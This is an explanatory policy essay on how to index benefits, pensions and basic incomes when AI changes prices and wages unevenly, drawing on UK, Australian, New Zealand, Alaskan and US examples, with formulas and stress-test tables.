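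The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the change in September 2026 and wants to use the savings to help pay for a National Care Service (Self, 2026, *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*). The protected share will be the full new pension's value relative to average earnings in 2029–30, according to an official answer (Stedman-Scott and Sherlock, 2026, *State Retirement Pensions*). Bell (2026, *The Future of the Triple Lock*) defends the plan for the government and puts the savings at £15 billion a year by 2040 and £50 billion in 2050, before adjusting for inflation. The IFS's response is fairly favourable (Cribb, 2026, *New triple lock much improved but not perfect*). One weakness is that the 2.5 percent minimum can delay the return to the protected share for a long time. Curtice and Clegg found that if a similar rule had applied since 2012, the pension in 2030 would still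 be about 5 percent higher than under an earnings link.

That minimum would determine the payment in the ten-year scenario. Wages rise by 0.5 percent a year and average prices fall, so the present and adjusted triple locks both raise the payment by 2.5 percent a year, to $1,280 by the end. This is more than enough for the old basket, but only by luck. If general inflation adds about 28 percent to all prices and wages over the decade, earnings grow by 3 percent a year and the minimum no longer has an effect. The payment then reaches $1,341, but the old basket costs $1,482.

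Curtice and Clegg also argue that a pension can't outgrow earnings forever, because earnings provide much of the tax revenue that pays for it. AI could weaken this argument by shifting income from wages to capital. In Bastani and colleagues' benchmark scenario, total tax receipts grow by a little over 10 percent with tax rates unchanged, almost four times as much as wages. Benefits could outgrow wages for some time without outgrowing revenue, though this would leave less of the revenue for public services.

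### Different rules for pensioners and the unemployed

Australia adjusts its age pension twice a year by the CPI or the living cost index for pensioners and beneficiaries, whichever has risen more. If a couple's combined pension is then below a benchmark of 41.76 percent of average male earnings, the government raises it to that level. When prices outpace wages, the pension can rise above the benchmark, and wages then have to catch up before they push it higher. The wage part of the rule therefore works much like a smoothed earnings link and has no ratchet of its own.

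JobSeeker, the Australian payment for unemployed people, is indexed only to the CPI. In the mid-1990s a single unemployed adult received roughly nine-tenths as much as a single pensioner. By late 2025 the pension was about A$1,180 a fortnight and JobSeeker about A$790, or two-thirds as much, despite some extra increases to JobSeeker. Different indexing rules produced most of this gap over three decades, without any government having to announce that unemployed people should fall so far behind pensioners.

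New Zealand has tried linking working-age benefits to wages and to prices. In 2020 it linked its main benefits to average wages after tax. When inflation overtook wage growth in 2023, the government raised benefits with prices instead. A new government returned them to a permanent price link in 2024, which it expected to save about NZ$670 million over its forecast period, while officials warned that several thousand more children could end up in poverty. The public pension kept its wage link, and a couple's pension must be worth at least 65 percent of the average wage after tax.

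The usual argument for this difference is that unemployment payments should stay well below wages so that people have a reason to look for work, whereas pensioners have left the labour market. This is reasonable when jobs are available and people need the payment for only a few months. If AI leaves many people without work for years, they will be in much the same position as pensioners, but with a payment that falls further behind every year.

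### Payments tied to a fund or a tax

If wages stop growing with the economy, a government could tie payments to the income of capital owners instead. Growiec and colleagues favour a basic income indexed to capital income and paid for by taxing it, since they expect the owners of chips and robots to eventually receive nearly all income once AI can do all the work. Indexing to capital income would raise a $1,000 payment to $1,230 in the benchmark EU scenario. In the ten-year scenario, if wages start at 60 percent of national income, capital income grows by 93 percent and the payment reaches about $1,930.

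Capital income is much less steady than wages, however, as Alaska's experience shows. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Leaving out administrative costs, the formula in state law gives each of the *N* eligible residents

$$D_t=\frac{0.105}{N_t}\sum_{k=0}^{4}F_{t-k}$$

where *F* is the fund's realised income in a year. Adding up five years should smooth the payment, but the dividend still jumped from $900 in 2013 to $1,884 in 2014, when the losses of the financial crisis dropped out of the sum.

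Political decisions have made Alaska's dividend even less predictable. The governor cut it roughly in half in 2016, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature doesn't have to follow the dividend formula. The legislature now decides each year how to divide the fund's money between dividends and public services. Residents received $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off energy payment), $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then as it did in 2025.

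A household can use an unpredictable dividend to repair a car or pay off debt, but it can't rely on one to cover the rent. A fund link is therefore better suited to a payment on top of basic support than to the support itself.

Tying payments to tax revenue protects the budget, but it also risks cutting payments in a recession, when work is hardest to find. Suppose a government reserves 2 percent of tax revenue for income support, which comes to $100 million a month, and divides it among 100,000 recipients. If a recession reduces revenue by 5 percent and increases the number of recipients by a quarter, each monthly payment falls from $1,000 to $760. A reserve fund built up in good years can soften such cuts if politicians don't spend the money before a recession.

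### Relative poverty lines as a check

Whichever link a government chooses, it can compare the resulting payments with a relative poverty line. Britain and the European Union usually draw the line at 60 percent of the median household income, adjusted for household size. The median is the income of the household in the middle, so raising payments to households that stay below the median doesn't move the line. The line works better as a check than as an index, partly because governments calculate it from surveys whose results take a year or more to appear.

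The check can miss a problem if it compares incomes before rent. Suppose the middle household has $2,500 a month and pays $600 in rent, while the recipient has $1,000 and pays $400. Over ten years, both incomes rise by 5 percent with wages and both rents rise by 50 percent. The recipient's income stays at 40 percent of the median, but what the recipient has left after rent falls from 32 percent of what the middle household has left to 26 percent. Restoring the 32 percent would take a payment of $1,145, close to the $1,160 cost of the old basket.

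A relative line can also make poverty appear to fall when poor people are no better off. If AI lowers most people's wages by 10 percent, the median falls too, and some recipients rise above the poverty line without being able to buy anything more. Britain therefore also counts people below a line fixed in one year and then raised only with prices. Neither line shows much about gains at the top. In the ten-year scenario, the middle household probably lives on wages, so the median rises far less than national income per head.

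Pensioner poverty in Britain shows why the check is useful even when a payment has a generous link. Curtice and Clegg find that relative poverty among pensioners, measured after housing costs, fell by 15.8 percentage points between 1997–98 and 2011–12. They attribute most of the fall to a means-tested minimum income for pensioners, which the government committed to raising with earnings. Poverty then rose by 2.3 points under the triple lock, because incomes grew faster for middle-income pensioners than for poorer ones and more pensioners rented privately. Bell cites official projections that poverty will fall under the government's plan, as more people retire with a full flat-rate pension and some private savings. Those projections could be too optimistic if rents rise as they do in the scenario, because linking the pension to earnings or average prices would not raise it enough to cover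 them.

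## Assembling the rule and testing it

A government can split a payment into parts and link each part to its own index. Without this split, a pension linked to earnings or average prices can fall behind rents, and a payment linked only to rents would not reflect what AI makes cheaper. The government also has to decide when payments change, whether they can fall and what happens when a price figure is missing.

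### Six steps and one formula

For the recipient in the ten-year scenario, a government could build the rule like this:

1. Write the aim into law. Here, the recipient should be able to go on buying the old basket, so the right payment is $1,160.
2. Divide the payment into elements wherever prices are likely to diverge or households' costs differ widely. The original $1,000 becomes $400 for rent, $100 for energy and $500 for everything else.
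3. Give each element an index. The rent element follows the tenant's actual rent up to a local ceiling, and the energy element follows household energy prices. The rest follows recipients' own spending, with AI services priced at the cheapest version that does the old job.
4. Choose the month whose prices count, the month in which the payment changes, and a substitute for any missing figure.
5. Add limits, such as a no-cut floor.
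6. Test the rule on several sets of price changes before adopting it, publish the results, and repeat the tests every year.

With *H* as the rent element, and *E* and *O* as the indexes for energy and everything else (both start at 1), the payment *B* is

$$B_t=\max\bigl\{B_{t-1},\;H_t+100\,E_t+500\,O_t\bigr\}$$

The sum on the right is the formula amount, and the comparison with last year's payment is the no-cut floor. After ten years the formula amount is $1,160, made up of $600 for rent, $140 for energy and $420 for the rest.

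| Rule | Payment | Compared with the cost of the old basket |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | $955 | −$205 |
| Average index with a no-cut floor | $1,000 | −$160 |
| Recipients' index | $1,160 | $0 |
| Separate elements, floor on the total | $1,160 | $0 |
| Separate elements, floor on each | $1,240 | +$80 |

The recipients' index and the separate elements give the same total because the elements start at what the recipient spends. The totals differ only for households whose rent or energy costs don't follow the average.

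A freeze on one element of a payment can cancel out increases in the others. The Resolution Foundation estimated that freezing Britain's housing allowance would help leave a working single parent in a typical area £129 a month worse off in real terms by 2029–30, even though the rest of Universal Credit was due to rise faster than prices. A law could require ministers to publish the effect on the whole payment whenever they freeze an element.

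### Where to put the no-cut floor

With a floor on each element, each amount rises when its prices rise but stays the same when they fall. In the scenario, the $500 for everything else stays at $500 although the recipient now needs only $420, which accounts for the extra $80. Dividing the payment into more elements increases the excess. If food, AI-exposed services and other goods each had a floor, the payment would be $1,255.

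The $80 disappears if general inflation raises all prices by more than about 19 percent over the decade, because the last element then ends above $500 anyway. The position of the floor therefore matters most when average inflation is very low, as it might be if AI made many services cheaper.

Even a floor on the total can lock in a temporary increase. If energy prices double one year and fall back the next, the formula amount goes from $1,000 to $1,100 and back, but the payment stays at $1,100. With 2 percent annual inflation, the formula amount then takes nearly five years to reach $1,100 again. The US government avoids this problem with its inflation-protected bonds. Under *31 C.F.R. Subpart D*, an investor who holds one to maturity gets the inflation-adjusted principal or the original amount, whichever is greater, so a temporary peak before maturity doesn't raise the principal repaid.

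A benefit could use the same kind of floor, fixed at the original $1,000, but recipients may have taken on commitments based on $1,100. A temporary supplement outside the floor would probably be a better way to cover an energy spike. The supplement would end when energy prices fell, or become part of the main payment if they stayed high for a year.

### Britain's delay in 2022

Britain raises most working-age benefits each April by the previous September's CPI inflation rate. That rate was 3.1 percent in September 2021, but inflation had reached 9 percent by the time benefits went up in April 2022. A household whose costs followed the CPI then needed £1,090 to buy what £1,000 had bought a year earlier, but a £1,000 benefit rose only to £1,031. The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee's *The cost of living* (2022) identified the seven-month delay as a big cause of pressure on claimants'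 finances. Inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in October 2022, according to the government's *Cost of Living Payments Evaluation*.

In *Benefit uprating during and after recessions*, the OBR, the official budget forecaster, expected benefits to lose about 5 percent of their real value in 2022–23, or £12 billion in total, and to regain most of that value a year later. The recovery was slower. In March 2023 the Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated that benefits would still be 6 percent below their pre-pandemic value after that April's increase and 2 percent below it a year later. Even a full recovery in the monthly rate wouldn't have repaid the money recipients had already gone without.

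Ministers said they couldn't act faster because staff had to enter changes to some older benefits by hand, which took months. They made one-off payments instead. In 2022–23, households on means-tested benefits got £650, pensioner households got £300 and people on disability benefits got £150. The next year the means-tested payment rose to £900, paid in three instalments.

Most people received the money without applying, and it helped. The committee's *Cost of living support payments* (2023) cites a survey in which 64 percent of recipients spent some of the first instalment on food. After three of the payments, demand at food banks in the Trussell Trust network was 15 to 23 percent lower than the trust expected, though each dip lasted only one to three weeks.

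The payment system could send only a single fixed amount, so a family with four children got the same as a single adult. A £650 payment was worth 11 percent of a year's benefit to someone on £500 a month, but less than 3 percent to a family on £2,000 a month. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that more than 600,000 working-age households would have less in 2023–24 than if benefits had kept up with inflation. Large families and families with a disabled member were especially likely to lose out.

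Eligibility depended on receiving a benefit in a particular month, so someone who earned £5 too much could lose nearly £300. The institute expected that, at each instalment, about 825,000 people would end up with less money than others who had earned slightly less. People who are paid weekly or every four weeks sometimes get an extra pay packet in one month, which can reduce that month's Universal Credit to zero. Benefit sanctions can also reduce it to zero. A UK Parliament committee warned the government in a letter that as many as 551,000 claimants may have missed a payment because of zero awards.

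The institute estimated that the one-off payments also cost about £2 billion more in 2023–24 than raising benefits on time would have. A percentage supplement would have avoided most of these problems, because it grows with the size of the award and shrinks gradually as earnings rise. In April 2022 a supplement of 5.7 percent would have raised £1,031 to £1,090.

Britain still uses September's inflation figure to set the following April's increase. The delay has mattered little so far for the April 2027 increase, since inflation was 3.5 percent in September 2026 and 3.6 percent in October (ONS, 2026).

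### Yearly, quarterly or triggered adjustments

Suppose the payment changes *g* months after the month whose prices count, and again every *n* months after that. With yearly inflation π, the payment falls short of current costs on average by about

$$\pi\,\frac{g+n/2}{12}$$

In Britain *g* is 7 and *n* is 12, so the average shortfall is thirteen months of inflation. A threshold rule changes the payment whenever prices have risen by a set percentage θ since the last adjustment, and its average shortfall is about θ/2 + π*g*/12.

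| Rule | Shortfall at 2% inflation | Shortfall at 10% inflation | Adjustments a year at 10% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, seven-month gap | 2.2% | 10.8% | 1 |
| Quarterly, two-month gap | 0.6% | 2.9% | 4 |
| 2 percent threshold, two-month gap | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5 |

A legislature can make up for a steady shortfall by setting the starting amount slightly higher, but not for a sudden jump in inflation. If inflation goes from 2 to 10 percent, the average shortfall grows by 8.7 percentage points under the yearly rule, 2.3 under the quarterly rule and 1.3 under the threshold rule.

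At 2 percent inflation, the threshold rule also needs only one adjustment a year, so most of its adjustments come when recipients need them. However, the threshold has to be based on recipients' own costs. In the ten-year scenario, these rise by about 1.5 percent a year and would trigger an increase roughly every sixteen months, while the average index falls and would never trigger one. Even with the right index, a 4 percent rent increase adds only 1.6 percent to the recipient's costs and wouldn't trigger an adjustment by itself, so the rent element should change as soon as the rent does.

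Governments have sometimes adjusted benefits more often or sooner than usual. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Housing Outlook Q4 2025*, Britain revised its housing allowance monthly when it introduced the allowance nationwide in 2008. Britain also brought a child benefit increase forward from April to January 2009 because of the financial crisis, according to the OBR. Until the mid-1980s, it often based increases on forecasts of inflation, which shorten the delay between price rises and benefit increases but have to be corrected when they turn out wrong.

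Frequent changes also have drawbacks. Monthly prices jump around, and recipients can plan more easily when the amount stays the same for a while. A sensible default is probably to adjust the amount yearly, with an extra increase in between if prices rise by 2 or 3 percent.

### When the price data are missing

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no survey prices for October. The missing October data did not affect Social Security's yearly adjustment because price collectors had already finished their work for September. According to Treasury & Risk (2025), the Bureau recalled staff during the shutdown to prepare the September index, which the Social Security Administration needed for the adjustment. If the shutdown had started a month earlier, one of the three months in the Social Security formula could have been missing.

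The US Treasury did need an October figure, for its inflation-protected bonds, and its rules already said how to calculate a substitute. As NISA's *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report* explains, the Treasury assumes that prices rose at the average monthly rate of the latest twelve months:

$$I_{\text{Oct}}=I_{\text{Sep}}\left(\frac{I_{\text{Sep}}}{I_{\text{Sep, previous year}}}\right)^{1/12}$$

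This gave 325.604, compared with 324.800 in September. The US Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* states that the department won't replace the figure even if the Bureau later reports a real one.

The substitute was probably too high. The index for November was 324.122, lower than in September, according to TreasuryDirect's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025). If the true October figure was halfway between those for September and November, a $1,000 monthly payment based on the substitute would have been about $3.50 too large.

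Bond traders need a final number, but a benefit agency can correct the error at the next adjustment without asking recipients to repay anything. The agency also needs a separate substitute for each element, because the average of the past year is a poor guide to energy prices in a month when they have just jumped. The Bureau told data users that it could not give specific guidance on the missing month, so the rule needs to specify the substitutes in advance.

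The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally estimates a missing price from similar items, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. Since it had no October survey prices, it reused the last ones it had. For rents, these came from April, when it had last visited the same homes, so the October rent index didn't change. The Bureau could have used a more realistic estimate, but it worried that a last-minute choice might look like manipulation. A new method would also have required software changes and public consultation.

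In *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI*, Bowman and Brown (2026) recalculated the rent index with alternative estimates. Published annual rent inflation for March 2026 was 2.56 percent, while the alternatives gave 2.81 to 3.11 percent. A $400 rent element that followed the published figure would have been $1 to $2.20 too small. By April, when the Bureau visited the same homes again, all the versions had nearly converged.

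A missing month can also affect the weights. The Census Bureau couldn't carry out the household spending survey in October and November 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked expert panels in May 2026 how to handle the gap. An index of recipients' spending relies on the same survey and uses a smaller sample from it.

### Pensions, unemployment benefits and basic incomes

The rule in the example suits someone who depends on a payment for years and rents a home. Other programmes need different choices.

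| | Pension | Short unemployment benefit | Universal basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Living standards over decades | The home and existing commitments during a job search | A share of the country's income |
| Main link | Recipients' own prices, checked against wages | Wages, when the claim starts | National income per head |
| Housing | Actual rent for tenants | Actual rent for the first months | Separate means-tested support |
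| Timing | Yearly, with a threshold | At the start of each claim | Yearly, using an average of several years |
| No-cut floor | On the total | Rarely matters | Well below the usual payment |

Pensioners have few ways to make up a shortfall, and small yearly errors add up over a long retirement. They therefore benefit most from accurate weights and a floor. If a legislature also wants pensions to keep up with wages, a smoothed earnings link can do that without the ratchet in Britain's triple lock.

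Someone who is out of work for four months may never receive a yearly adjustment, so the initial benefit matters more than later increases. Linking the maximum benefit to wages keeps it at roughly the same share of a lost salary. Covering the actual rent for a few months also saves people from leaving a home they could afford again once they find work. If AI keeps people out of work for years, this arrangement no longer suits them, and the government could move them to the pension rule after twelve months.

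Everyone receives a basic income, so raising it in line with rents could push rents up again, as in the city with a fixed housing stock. Housing support should therefore stay separate. Linking the payment to national income would raise it to $1,400 in the scenario and keep the programme's cost at the same share of the economy. However, a strict floor, which rules out any cut, would be expensive. If a basic income costs 25 percent of national income and the economy shrinks by 5 percent, keeping the payment unchanged raises its cost to 26.3 percent of national income. A lower floor, such as $900 for a payment of $1,000, would prevent severe cuts but allow small ones.

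### Signs that a rule is failing

Even a rule that passes its tests can go wrong later, and some of the evidence appears well before anyone recalculates the index.

| Warning sign | Where to find it | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| More recipients behind on rent or bills | Landlords' accounts, debt charities, household surveys | The payment is too low or arrives too late |
| Rents above the housing element | Benefit records that include rents | The ceiling is out of date |
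| Growing energy debt | The energy regulator's quarterly figures | The energy element is too small or too slow |
| Widening gaps between group indexes | Official indexes for income groups and pensioners | The weights no longer fit recipients |
| Large revisions | First and final versions of each index | The agency is using figures too early or from too small a sample |

British rents show how quickly a frozen ceiling goes out of date. The Chartered Institute of Housing's *Private rental households in receipt of universal credit* shows that rents exceeded the housing allowance for 45.5 percent of private renters on Universal Credit after the 2024 reset and for 52.0 percent a year later. According to Geraghty, average rents had risen 23.3 percent since the reset by October 2026.

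The share alone can be misleading, so an agency should also publish the size of the shortfalls. In 2025 the share was only 43.5 percent in London, although some of the largest shortfalls are there. The official data also can't show how rents compare with the housing support people actually receive, because Universal Credit arrives as one payment and any deductions apply to the whole of it, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Housing Benefit*.

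Energy debt is harder to interpret. *Debt strategy update*, from the British energy regulator Ofgem, puts household energy debt at £4.43 billion in June 2025, up 71 percent since 2023. The number of households in debt hadn't risen dramatically, so many of those already in debt were probably falling further behind. By early 2026 the total was £4.79 billion, and three-quarters of it had no repayment plan, according to BFY Group's *Domestic energy debt reaches £4.79bn as the intervention gap widens*.

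However, Energy UK's *Energy Debt Everyone Pays* (2026) points out that the sharp rise in debt came after the price peak of 2022 and 2023. The organisation, which represents suppliers, blames regulations that made it easier to get into debt and harder to get out. Suppliers have an interest in that explanation, but whatever the cause, the total includes old debts, so it is a poor guide to whether this year's payment is enough. The number of recipients who have newly fallen behind would be more useful. Ofgem's *Debt and arrears indicators* cover disconnections and accounts without a repayment plan, but for all customers, not just benefit recipients. A benefit agency would have to match supplier data with its own records and compare recipients with similar households that don't get the benefit.

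For group indexes, the agency could order a review once recipients' costs have risen 2 percentage points more than the index used to adjust the payment. The gap would reach that threshold in about nine years at the long-run American rate for the poorest fifth, and in about one year under the ten-year scenario.

### Stress tests

Bowman and Brown's method would also work for benefits. An agency can rerun past years with a different rule and see what recipients would have received. But prices have not diverged in any past decade as much as they do in the scenario, so the agency also has to invent some tests. All the rules below have a no-cut floor, and the separate elements use actual rents and the lowest-price rule for AI services.

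| Test | Cost of the old basket | Average index | National recipients' index | Elements, floor on the total | Elements, floor on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-year scenario | $1,160 | $1,000 | $1,160 | $1,160 | $1,240 |
| The same with 2 percent average inflation | $1,482 | $1,220 | $1,482 | $1,482 | $1,482 |
| Local rents double | $1,360 | $1,000 | $1,160 | $1,360 | $1,440 |
| AI services improve but bills don't fall | $1,235 | $1,000 | $1,160 | $1,235 | $1,240 |
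| AI lowers rents and energy prices | $810 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agency should choose a pass mark before it sees the results. If the payment has to cover at least 97 percent of the old basket, the average index fails every test except the last. The national recipients' index passes the first two but covers only 85 percent of the basket where local rents double.

Other tests should cover delays, political decisions and missing data. Suppose energy prices double just after the month used to set the yearly increase, and the recipient needs another $100 a month. Under a yearly rule like Britain's, they could go without it for up to eighteen months and lose $1,800, while under a threshold rule with a two-month gap they would lose about $200. If the government freezes the rent element for four years while rents rise as in the scenario, the recipient ends up $70 a month short.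 To test how well it fills in missing data, the agency can delete one month at a time from past data and compare the substitute figures with the real ones.

The last row of the table covers the case where the basic forecast is wrong. AI could make building cheaper, let more people work far from expensive cities or help run power grids more efficiently. Rents also fall in Song's model when cheaper AI services lead people to spend more on them in total. The test assumes that rents fall by 20 percent and energy prices by 30 percent, while other prices change as in the scenario.

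Without a floor, the average index would reduce the payment to $745, which is $65 less than the old basket costs. This index gives AI services too much weight whether rents rise or fall, so recipients lose in both cases. An index of recipients' costs would give $810, which is the right amount for tenants whose landlord has lowered the rent. A tenant still paying $400 in rent would need $890, which is another reason to use actual rents.

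With the floor, every rule pays $1,000, or $190 more than the old basket costs. A legislature may be willing to let recipients keep the gain until prices recover, especially if other people's incomes are growing. If it would rather spend the money elsewhere, it could allow cuts of up to 1 percent a year, which would take about 21 years to bring the payment down to $810.
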